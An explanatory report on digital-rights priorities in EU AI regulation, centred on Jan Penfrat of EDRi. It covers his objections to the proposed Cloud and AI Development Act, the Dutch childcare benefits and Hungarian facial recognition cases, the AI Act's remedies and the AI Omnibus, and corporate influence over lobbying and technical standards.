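# Jan Penfrat's digital-rights view of what AI regulation should prioritize

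## Jan Penfrat, EDRi and the record of his statements on AI

Jan Penfrat is a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of civil society organisations that defend rights and freedoms in the digital age. The digital-rights view of AI regulation starts from the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and access to a court. Its supporters want public authorities to write and enforce the rules. They distrust self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and no public authority can enforce them. Other participants in the debate focus on safety, and want regulation to deal first with severe harm from the most capable models, including loss of human control.

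Penfrat has signed few texts on AI. His main statements concern data centres, cloud computing and the power of large technology companies. Much of the detailed digital-rights argument about AI comes from his EDRi colleagues or from coalitions of organisations rather than from Penfrat himself.

### Career and role at EDRi

Penfrat started his career as a policy consultant for the lobbying firm EUTOP, according to his speaker profile at re:publica, a German conference on digital society. He has also covered open source software, security and internet regulation as a freelancer for Golem.de, a German technology news site. He co-founded the Privacy Training Center, a Belgian non-profit.

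An undated European Internet Forum profile lists Penfrat's fields at EDRi as freedom of expression and information online, platform regulation and cross-border access to data. It puts EDRi's membership at 44 organisations, though the number may have changed since. BeLibre (2026), a group concerned with privacy, security and digital sovereignty, announced on 27 November that Penfrat was joining its board and described his EDRi work as platform regulation, "the DSA and the DMA". The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content and advertising. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach their customers. Neither source lists AI among his fields.

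Other people handled EDRi's work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Sarah Chander led that work while the EU institutions drafted the law, and Ella Jakubowska has spoken for EDRi on it. Penfrat had some part in later work, as a 2024 civil society report on enforcing the Act acknowledges him as a contributor. The acknowledgement does not show which passages he worked on or whether he agrees with every recommendation, and EDRi's positions on the Act can't be attributed to him unless he has repeated them himself.

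### How the AI Act works

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls the law the first-ever legal framework on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places (recognising people from a distance by their faces or bodies, usually without their active involvement). It classes some systems as high-risk because of where people use them, for example in welfare, policing or hiring, and allows them only under added duties. The provider, who develops such a system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the company or public authority that uses the system, has separate duties, and some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first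 use. Transparency duties apply to certain other systems, so a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots, must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers of general-purpose models can show compliance through a voluntary 2025 code of practice. A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed some of the Act's duties.

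### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Penfrat's most substantial recent text on AI policy is about the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026 as part of a "tech sovereignty package" that also covers semiconductors and open source software. Unlike the AI Act, which regulates what people may do with AI and on what conditions, CADA is about who supplies the computing power that AI runs on and how much of it Europe should build.

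In European Parliament Research's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), Tristan Marcelin traces the idea to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which Draghi argued that computing and AI would drive long-term growth and eventually raise living standards. The Commission's impact assessment identifies two problems, a lack of computing capacity in the EU and dependence on non-EU cloud and AI providers, and treats them as consecutive stages of one value chain.

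The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) gives figures for the second problem. Three non-EU "hyperscalers", or very large cloud companies, control over 70% of the European cloud market. The share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. The Commission is concerned that foreign laws can reach data these companies hold in Europe, and may conflict with EU fundamental rights and data protection rules. It is also concerned that a foreign company or government could unilaterally cut off a service. The first concern is itself about rights, so the dispute over CADA is not simply between rights and industry.

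To deal with the shortage, the Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reach the capacity it considers necessary by 2035. Authorities would support "strategic projects" chosen for innovation, sustainability or a better geographic spread. The proposal would also create acceleration zones, where data centres would get permits through a streamlined procedure (Karniyevich and Fazlioglu, 2026, *The EU's proposed CADA*). A research programme would fund energy-efficient computing and frontier, industrial and physical AI.

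Dependence gets a separate mechanism, which works through public purchasing:

1. The EU sets auditable criteria for how "sovereign" a cloud service is, with four assurance levels.
2. Assessors check individual services against the criteria, and a service that passes gets formal recognition at its level.
3. Each member state carries out a risk assessment to decide which parts of its public sector, and which uses, need a service at which level.
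4. Public bodies buy accordingly. They may give weight to the value that an offer adds in the EU, and may buy jointly, which the Commission hopes will create openings for smaller European providers.

The Commission presents all this as a complement to existing law. In its memorandum, it notes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The DMA, which Penfrat works on, can restrain a dominant cloud company but does nothing to promote the use of sovereign services. By June 2026, the Commission had not designated any cloud provider as a gatekeeper. It had opened three market investigations into cloud computing in November 2025, two of them to decide whether particular providers should get that status.

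### Penfrat's objections

On 17 October 2026, Penfrat announced a first commentary on the proposal, written with Chloé Berthélémy. In his post, Penfrat (2026) wrote that the regulation represents "everything that's wrong with Europe's current approach" to digital sovereignty, but he did not give his reasons there. The commentary uses nearly the same sentence as its title. EDRi published it on its website, so the judgment appears under the organisation's name as well as theirs.

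*'More and more data centres in Belgium' under latest EU plans* (2026) quotes Penfrat's specific objections. He spoke to The Brussels Times for the article in June, about a week after the Commission presented the package and four months before the October text. The quotations concern the whole package, so they can't replace the October text, which he and Berthélémy wrote about CADA alone.

Penfrat objects mainly to the plan's purpose. He said the package assumes that building more and more data centres "will magically make the EU more 'competitive'". He accused the Commission of confusing digital sovereignty with competitiveness, which in his view means putting public money into AI data centres "at any cost". The memorandum gives him some support, since it lists "economic security, sovereignty, resilience, and competitiveness" together as reasons for building. But "magically" is unfair, because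 the Commission does offer a mechanism, arguing that too little capacity at home pushes European companies onto foreign infrastructure and makes the EU less attractive to investors. That argument is open to doubt, and ARTICLE 19 does doubt it, as discussed below, but Penfrat's June remarks do not answer it.

He also objected to the plan for "bulldozing through the guardrails that protect people and the planet", and named data rights, environmental protection, economic justice and the redistribution of power as what it would push aside. If the EU adopts the package as proposed, he expects more data centres in Belgium and elsewhere with "little to no consideration of people's local preferences". This is a reasonable worry, because the package streamlines permits and a faster procedure usually leaves neighbours less time to object. In its memorandum, the Commission promises to consider grid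 capacity and balance between member states in siting, but neither is the same as consulting residents.

On energy and water, Penfrat warned that Europe could follow the United States, where, he said, prices are rising and people are having to limit their own use for the sake of data centres. The Brussels Times reported that Belgium has 47 data centres, 18 of them in the Brussels region. Google disclosed in 2023 that its Saint-Ghislain site uses a million cubic metres of water a year, which the Walloon non-profit Canopea estimates is as much as 10,000 households use. That figure covers one site and is little evidence about prices across Europe. A study by the University of Mons and Deloitte credits Google's Belgian investments with €697 million of GDP between 2022 and 2024. Google circulated the study, which is a reason to read it with care but doesn't refute it. The Commission says it will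 tie support to sustainability, using a rating scheme under the Energy Efficiency Directive. It concedes in its memorandum that the directive gives operators no incentive to do better beyond transparency and reputation, and CADA is supposed to add a further incentive.

Penfrat was more careful about who would gain, saying that how far US companies can benefit "remains to be seen" but that they will probably profit at least from the general boost to an industry they dominate. Marcelin's briefing for European Parliament Research describes the proposal's opponents as mostly non-EU stakeholders, who fear for their access to the European cloud market and call the plan discriminatory. Unlike them, Penfrat worries that the plan may be too favourable to the companies it is supposed to displace.

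Two of his remarks went further than he could support. He dismissed the idea that Europe might beat the US and China in "their imaginary AI race" without addressing whether dependence on foreign providers is dangerous even without a race. He also said that so far nobody in the AI industry makes any money except the chip designer Nvidia. Taken literally, that is false, because the companies that manufacture Nvidia's chips also profit from the demand for them. The narrower point, that Europe may be subsidising a business with uncertain returns, still holds.

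### Capacity or control

ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, had made a more developed argument in *EU: Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control*, just before the Commission published its proposal. The organisation disputes that Europe is short of data centres, saying the claim lacks sufficient evidence, and argues that Europe lacks competitive software instead. A public body that has built its work around Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's databases and identity systems cannot easily leave, however many server halls Europe has. ARTICLE 19 also suspects that an apparent shortage may be partly artificial, if dominant providers reserve capacity speculatively, but says this needs research.

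This challenges the weakest part of the Commission's case. Three companies dominate the market with a 70% share, but that does not show a shortage of data centres, and much of the capacity already in Europe belongs to those companies: Google runs the Saint-Ghislain site, and Microsoft has invested in three data centres around Brussels. Utilisation data could settle much of the dispute. If European providers are full and turning customers away, the Commission is right that capacity is the bottleneck. If they have room to spare and customers stay with Amazon anyway, building more data centres will not make those customers less dependent. ARTICLE 19 asks for this check before any public money goes into expansion, and wants cloud companies to publish their utilisation and prices. It also recommends a public marketplace for basic cloud services, funding to turn existing open source software into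 alternatives fit for large organisations, and a duty on essential services to map their dependencies and maintain a way to exit them.

Some of this criticism is out of date because ARTICLE 19 was writing before the final text existed. It complained that the Commission treated governance as an afterthought. The published proposal includes a sovereignty framework, compulsory risk assessments, purchasing criteria and an emphasis on open source, all of which at least resemble things ARTICLE 19 wanted.

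In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) examined that part of the published text and concluded that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up an open European alternative. One reason they give is that the Commission describes dependence as a sovereignty issue but handles it with information security tools. *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), from Irion's institute at the University of Amsterdam, also raises concerns about the rapid expansion of data centres and the limited attention to sustainability and social impact. These concerns, from people who had studied the legal text, are close to what Penfrat said in June.

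The proposal is not yet law. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency in the second half of 2026, aims to deliver a progress report by the end of the year.

### Which priorities are his

In the June interview, Penfrat did not discuss the AI Act's bans, its high-risk duties or the code of practice, and the €151 million figure for Big Tech lobbying is the newspaper's, not his. Besides the texts on CADA, his record includes short social media posts, some of them from September 2026 on AI companies' warnings about their own technology. In August, Penfrat (2026) compared helping friends and relatives leave Big Tech services to freeing people one at a time from the simulated world in *The Matrix*. He admitted that the numbers are tiny but wrote that "if you get the right people, they're enough for a revolution". The post does not mention AI, but it shows that he treats dependence on a few companies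 as a political problem that individuals can start to address without waiting for regulation.

Penfrat mostly states objections, so it takes a small step of inference to turn them into priorities. With that allowance, they divide as follows.

- **Penfrat's own:** data rights and environmental protection should not give way to a drive for competitiveness, and people should have a say over the data centres built near them (June 2026).
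- **Penfrat's own:** power should move away from the largest technology companies, and public money for AI should not strengthen them (June 2026; the August post points the same way without mentioning AI).
- **Penfrat's and Berthélémy's, in a text that EDRi published:** Europe needs a different approach to digital sovereignty from the one in CADA (October 2026).
- **EDRi's:** the AI Act should protect fundamental rights, a case that Chander and Jakubowska made in public. Penfrat's documented share in it is the acknowledgement in the 2024 report on enforcement.

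## Cases of harm, and what the AI Act gives the people affected

The argument for putting fundamental rights first relies heavily on harm that public authorities have already done with automated systems. For example, the Dutch tax authority used risk scores on parents, and Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition against people at banned Pride marches. EDRi staff and coalition partners, rather than Penfrat, wrote the texts that make this argument.

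### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later, so a parent can end up owing money. From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims an official should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model was trained on earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims without knowing why the scores were high.

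Not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data. The newspaper Trouw reported in 2021 that a low income also raised the score.

The financial ruin came from what officials did after a parent received a high score. They stopped payments and reclaimed a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. They also marked many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. An early official estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and the number of recognised victims has since risen well above that. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020)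 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament for passing an unforgiving law, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

Those 26,000 parents were victims of a whole policy, and the figure doesn't show how many of them the model selected. Investigators selected many families without it, by targeting every client of a childminding agency they suspected. There is strong evidence that the model discriminated, but much weaker evidence that it caused most of the damage.

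### Hungary's facial recognition law

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended its laws on assemblies, on infractions (offences too minor to count as crimes) and on facial recognition, within 24 hours and without public debate. From 15 April, police could ban marches that "promote" homosexuality, and attending one became an infraction. Euronews (2025) put the fine at 200,000 forint, about €500. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) added that the state could collect such fines like taxes, with no effective remedy. The law firm CMS notes in *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly* that the government's stated reason was child protection.

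Until then, police could use facial recognition for an infraction only if it carried a custodial sentence. Now they could use it for any infraction, even jaywalking. In EDRi's *Legal analysis*, EDRi and three partner organisations reconstruct the procedure from the statutes:

1. Police take a still image of a face, which the groups expect to come from police video of the march.
2. They connect directly to the system of the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, whose register holds biometric templates made from photos on identity cards, passports and driving licences.
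3. The software turns the image into a template and returns codes for the five closest matches.
4. Police decide which match may be the suspect and request the photos from the government databases.

In the institute's standard procedure, two experts must independently confirm a match. The automatic procedure has no such step, so an officer choosing among five similar faces is the main protection against a false match.

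Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement, with three exceptions. EDRi and its partners argue that none of them covers Pride, which is hard to dispute. The difficulty lies in the terms "real-time" and "law enforcement".

The Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. Commission guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. The groups reason that Hungarian police can open an infraction case on the spot and already have a live connection to the institute, so they could identify someone during a march. The groups concede that this rests on assumptions about police practice, and they filed a freedom of information request to test them.

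"Law enforcement" in the Act refers mainly to criminal offences, but Hungary classes attending a banned march as an infraction. The groups reply that Hungarian data protection law treats infractions as law enforcement, and that European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label. Organising a banned march is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so the same footage would serve to enforce both the infraction and the crime.

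The argument about law enforcement is the stronger one. On timing, the groups show that Hungarian law leaves room for near-instant identification, but the Act bans only the actual use of a real-time system. This matters because the Act treats retrospective identification only as high-risk, as Liberties notes in *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, and the high-risk duties had not started in 2025. If police had waited until the evening to identify marchers, the marchers could have relied on data protection law and the Charter but would have had almost no protection from the AI Act. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who monitors the Act, told Euronews that the plan breached it. EDRi and its partners acknowledged that no court had yet interpreted the Act.

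Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a municipal event, and more than 100,000 people defied the ban, according to the Washington Blade (2025). Pécs Pride, on 4 October, was the first to fall fully under the new laws. Police banned it, Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, and people marched anyway. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) described these events in a guest article for EDRi, *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), and called for infringement proceedings and interim measures to stop the use of the laws. ECNL does not report that police identified anyone by facial recognition. It describes harm from the ban and from the fear of being identified, which can keep people at home whether or not the cameras work. Hungarian groups wrote in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási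 javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for reforming the assembly law, that authorities had opened criminal proceedings against peaceful demonstrators and that hundreds of thousands of people had faced the threat of fines.

Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election, and police approved that year's Budapest Pride. On 13 October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the child protection law (Meduza, *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions*, 2026). That should remove much of the ground for banning Pride. But the facial recognition power comes from separate statutes, and ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* lists its repeal as something campaigners still had to win after the change of government.

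### From single cases to a general argument

Case studies like these can show that a harm happened and how it came about, but not how common it is. The known cases are a poor sample because it usually takes a stubborn lawyer, journalist or politician to expose a scandal. Nobody has a reliable count of the European welfare agencies that use similar scores without harm, or with harm that no one has noticed. The Hungarian case is even weaker evidence of frequency, since it involves one government that voters have since removed.

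In its 2020 explainer *Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Rights*, EDRi generalised from earlier cases. Its Dutch example is SyRI, a system that built risk profiles of individuals to detect benefit fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that SyRI violated the right to private life (EDRi misdates the ruling to 2019). According to EDRi, the court also noted that the government had used SyRI mainly in poor and migrant neighbourhoods, which could lead to discrimination.

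EDRi claims that the same technology harms marginalised groups more. Whether it does depends partly on where authorities use it, because people in a targeted neighbourhood face more checks even if the software makes no mistakes. It also depends on what the software learns. In predictive policing, where tools forecast who will commit crimes and where, a postcode can stand in for race because police have watched some areas more than others. Deleting the nationality field from the Dutch model, for instance, would not have solved this problem while income and other proxies remained.

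EDRi is especially worried about public authorities' use of AI, because people may not know about the systems, consent to them or be able to contest them. A parent who needs childcare benefit can't switch tax authorities the way a shopper can switch retailers. Most of the bans, or "red lines", that EDRi proposed would apply to the state, including those on predictive policing, indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public and the use of AI as the sole means of deciding who gets essential public services. That last ban would not have covered the Dutch model, because an official reviewed the high-scoring claims.

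The point about exit is good, but it supports strict rules wherever people lack a choice. A jobseeker who meets the same screening software at every large employer has little more choice than a benefit claimant, and EDRi lists recruitment among its concerns. A better reason for singling out the state is that it can fine, deport or imprison people. Governments can fairly answer that they have a duty to detect fraud and that human caseworkers discriminate too. EDRi replies that efficiency cannot justify violating rights, and that automation discriminates on a larger scale and less transparently. The claim about scale is plausible, but the explainer does not directly compare software with the caseworkers it replaced.

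### One wrongly flagged person under the AI Act

Suppose that in 2028 a welfare agency's software wrongly flags a mother as a likely fraudster. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and the duties for those systems apply from 2 December 2027. These duties may not protect her yet, because if the system was on the market before that date and its design has not changed significantly, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to comply under the AI Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rest of this example therefore assumes that the system is new.

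Article 49 requires the provider to register the system in a public EU database and the agency, as a public authority, to register its use. The mother can look up what the system is for and roughly how it works, and read a summary of the agency's impact assessment. The duty on public deployers was a campaign success, according to Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint scorecard by a coalition that included EDRi. But she has to know that the database exists, and it contains nothing about her case. The coalition also objected that providers may decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. The objection is weaker for a fraud score, because systems that profile people cannot use that exemption.

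Article 27 requires the agency to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that sets out the groups the system is likely to affect, the risks to them, the human oversight and the steps the agency will take if something goes wrong. An honest assessment of the Dutch model would have had to mention parents without Dutch nationality. The coalition complains that the agency must list risks but has no explicit duty to decide whether they are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. The agency also need not consult anyone affected. Under the Omnibus, it may copy or refer to parts of its data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This saves duplicate work but also makes it easier to complete the assessment as a formality.

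Next, Article 26 requires the agency to tell her that she is subject to a high-risk system if the system makes or helps make decisions about her. A line on the application form might be enough. The agency does not have to volunteer her score or reveal that it triggered the check, so the notice gives her a reason to ask questions but little to contest.

The mother can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not oblige it to decide her case or restore her benefit. The coalition doubted that these regulators could hold violators to account, and criticised the lack of a right for public interest organisations to complain. The adopted text is better on that last point than the scorecard suggests, because "any natural or legal person" with grounds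 to suspect an infringement may complain, and that includes associations, which are legal persons. Article 85 still gives the mother no right to have an organisation represent her.

Her strongest individual right is in Article 86, which lets her demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions that the agency bases on the system's output and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and a flag may not count as such a decision. If the software flags her file and an official examines it before stopping her payments, the agency can argue that it based the decision on the official's findings. The Dutch authority used its model this way. Unless courts read Article 86 broadly, it could fail to cover the kind of case that best shows why people need it.

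An equality body or data protection authority could look for a pattern behind her case by comparing who gets flagged. Article 77, as amended, entitles these bodies to information and documentation that companies and agencies keep under the Act. They must request it from the market surveillance authority, which gets it from the provider or agency where necessary and must respond without undue delay. Rights bodies also keep any power under other laws to ask the agency directly. But their access under Article 77 depends on a regulator that may itself have overlooked the problem, and the mother can alert a rights body but cannot make it investigate.

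She still has to bring an ordinary appeal under national law to get her money back, and she could use the registration, the assessment and the explanation as evidence. Dutch parents could appeal too, but for years the courts sided with the tax authority.

### Exceptions for policing, migration and national security

If a police force or border agency had flagged her, she could find out less about the system. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the database, with less information, and the authorities do not publish summaries of their impact assessments. For "exceptional reasons of public security" they may also skip notifying the regulator of an assessment's outcome. The bans also leave gaps in these areas. Emotion recognition, for example, is illegal at work and in schools but not in a police interview or at a border. Large EU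 migration databases such as Eurodac have until 2030 to comply.

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Governments gave reasons for all this. When they announced the political deal in December 2023, they said that police needed to keep using AI in their vital work and that sensitive operational data had to stay confidential. A public entry detailing how a police system works could help suspects evade it. They also cited the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. To justify live facial recognition, they pointed to urgent cases such as abducted children, imminent terrorist attacks and suspects in serious crimes.

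The coalition accepts that national security can justify exceptions, but wants authorities to assess them case by case under the Charter. It argues that a blanket exemption contradicts the case law of the EU Court of Justice and would let a government introduce biometric mass surveillance just by invoking national security. The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security, so a system that police also use against ordinary crime falls under the Act. But the coalition sees no clear national procedure for checking a government's claim.

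The coalition also objects that the Act opens the way to legal live facial recognition for the first time in the EU, although each state must still pass its own law before police can use it. It is just as worried about retrospective recognition, which it believes might be permitted on suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than under existing data protection law.

Secrecy about a current investigation is easy to defend, but the governments' reasons do not justify hiding from the public that a police force uses a certain type of system. These exceptions are most likely to affect migrants and over-policed communities, the people EDRi says are harmed most.

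### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses such as welfare, policing and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

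The delay postpones only the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties of their providers and deployers. It does not postpone the articles on registration, complaints, explanations and rights bodies. In practice, it probably delays registration and explanations too, because both depend on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rule does not apply yet. Complaints about banned practices are not affected, because they do not depend on that rule.

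The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have deleted the duty to register systems that are on the high-risk list but that providers have exempted as harmless. Parliament and Council kept the duty, calling registration "crucial" for public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers must still register which of the Act's conditions for an exemption they rely on, although they no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. A journalist can therefore find out which condition a company invoked, but not why it thinks its system meets that condition. Providers must document that reasoning, which only national authorities can request.

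Other changes have less to do with redress. Companies must now "support" AI literacy among staff but need not guarantee any level of it, and smaller firms get simpler paperwork. Providers and deployers of more kinds of systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A welfare agency could use such data to check whether it flags minorities more often, but the new provision does not require it to.

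From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans "nudifier" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent. A provider breaks it by building a system for this purpose, or by lacking reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A user breaks it by using a system to make the material. Legislators justified the ban by describing such images as sexual violence, in particular against women, so the Omnibus can't fairly be called a pure retreat from fundamental rights.

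Supporters of the delay argue that technical standards and national regulators were both late, so companies would have had to meet their duties before anyone could tell them how, and at a higher cost. Some of those companies had lobbied for more time. In the recitals, legislators maintain that the changes do not lower the level of protection. In November 2025, EDRi and more than a hundred other organisations had opposed the wider package, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification.

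Supporters of the delay are right that duties without standards or regulators would have protected people poorly. But protection also depends on when the duties start, and the people these systems score did not cause the delay. The delay also lets more systems qualify for the grace period meant for older ones. An agency that puts a new fraud model into service in November 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, while one that does so a month later must comply at once.

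## Who writes the rules: lobbying, technical standards and the code of practice

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. A private committee writes those standards, and more than half of its known members work for companies or consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches lobbying, argues in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) that corporations are in effect writing the rules for their own AI products. If so, this works much like self-regulation, even though the law is binding. EDRi and 42 other organisations made a milder version of the charge in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which, like *Bias baked in*, is not Penfrat's own text. The letter pointed to criticism that industry had heavily influenced both the standards and the code of practice.

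The comparison fails if taken literally, because public authorities can enforce the AI Act and fine companies that break it. It holds only to the extent that companies decide what a duty means in practice and no outsider checks whether they have met it.

### Meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts meetings on AI in 2023, when the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the Act. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had registered 277 by mid-October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. That is two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Industry's share was higher at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The Parliament figures come from searching registered meetings for any mention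 of AI, so they leave out unregistered meetings and those with vague titles.

The Act regulates companies, and there are far more of them than digital rights groups, so an industry majority is to be expected. The rise in industry's share and the Commission's seven-to-one ratio are harder to explain this way.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculate from declarations in the EU transparency register that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a newer but much lower total of €73 million, because it includes only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Their spending has grown by 57.8% since 2020. *Innovation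 or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million.

Companies declare these sums themselves. LobbyControl found at least 16 implausibly high entries among the 189 largest declared budgets across all industries, and worries that other companies declare too little. The totals also cover lobbying on every EU law, including the DSA and the DMA.

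Even perfect figures on lobbying would not prove that lobbyists changed a particular clause. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other, and by June Parliament had settled on lighter duties for the models behind such systems. Lobbying may explain the change, but so may the objection of the conservative MEP Axel Voss that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk. In the later talks, France resisted strict duties because it wanted its own AI industry.

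The companies' written demands are better evidence, because they can be compared with the final law. Some of them failed:

- Microsoft wanted to limit the duty to reveal the use of AI to images, audio and video, and Google wanted to limit it to deepfakes. The Act covers chatbots as well.
- Both wanted to drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material. The Act requires a summary of the training content.
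- Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models. The Act has one.

Industry did better with the exemption that lets providers decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. Parliament's own lawyers warned that the exemption gave companies wide discretion and seemed to contradict the law's aim, but negotiators agreed to a version of it. Industry influence is a reasonable explanation, though legislators may also have wanted to spare providers of harmless systems the paperwork.

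### How a harmonised standard is made

Under the Act, the remaining risk of a high-risk system must be "acceptable", but the text does not say how much bias is acceptable or how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details, in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. On 22 May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and human oversight.
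2. Experts in the working groups of a joint committee, JTC 21, write drafts and look for consensus. They often start from an existing international standard.
3. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry on each draft before final adoption, as the European Trade Union Confederation explains in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Work in progress is confidential.
4. National standards bodies vote on the draft. Each forms its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.
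5. The Commission assesses the finished standard. If it accepts the text, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the law then presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the matching duty.

Companies may prove compliance in another way, but the extra cost and trouble usually lead them to follow the standard, as the legal scholar Martin Ebers notes in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). For most high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The comparison with self-regulation is most convincing here, because a company can help write the standard and then check its own product against it, and the regulator has to start from the presumption that the product complies. Under Article 82, however, a regulator can still demand changes to a compliant system that endangers fundamental rights.

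### Who sits on the AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Commission put the real number of experts at more than 200. The researchers see no reason to suspect a bias in their sample, but consultants may well be more likely than trade unionists to list such a role on LinkedIn. Still, the few national membership lists that are public show a similar pattern. Industry has more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch mirror committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

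These counts are weaker evidence that American technology giants dominate. Of the 54 company representatives, more than half work for European firms and nearly a quarter work for US ones. That is about 13 people from US firms, as many as civil society has. The investigation relies on interviews, many of them anonymous, for its claim of American dominance. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to voice similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to reveal their clients. Microsoft staff regularly head at least three national delegations, although they must present the position their national committee has agreed.

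The main burden of standards work for a civil society group is time. The group also normally has to pay a membership fee to a national standards body, and experts usually cover their own travel and hotels. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, a right to take part and some EU funding, but no vote. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the trade unions, said attending meetings and consolidating all the feedback was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Many draft standards draw on international ones, and a group that also wanted to influence those would need to double its resources, according to Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC.

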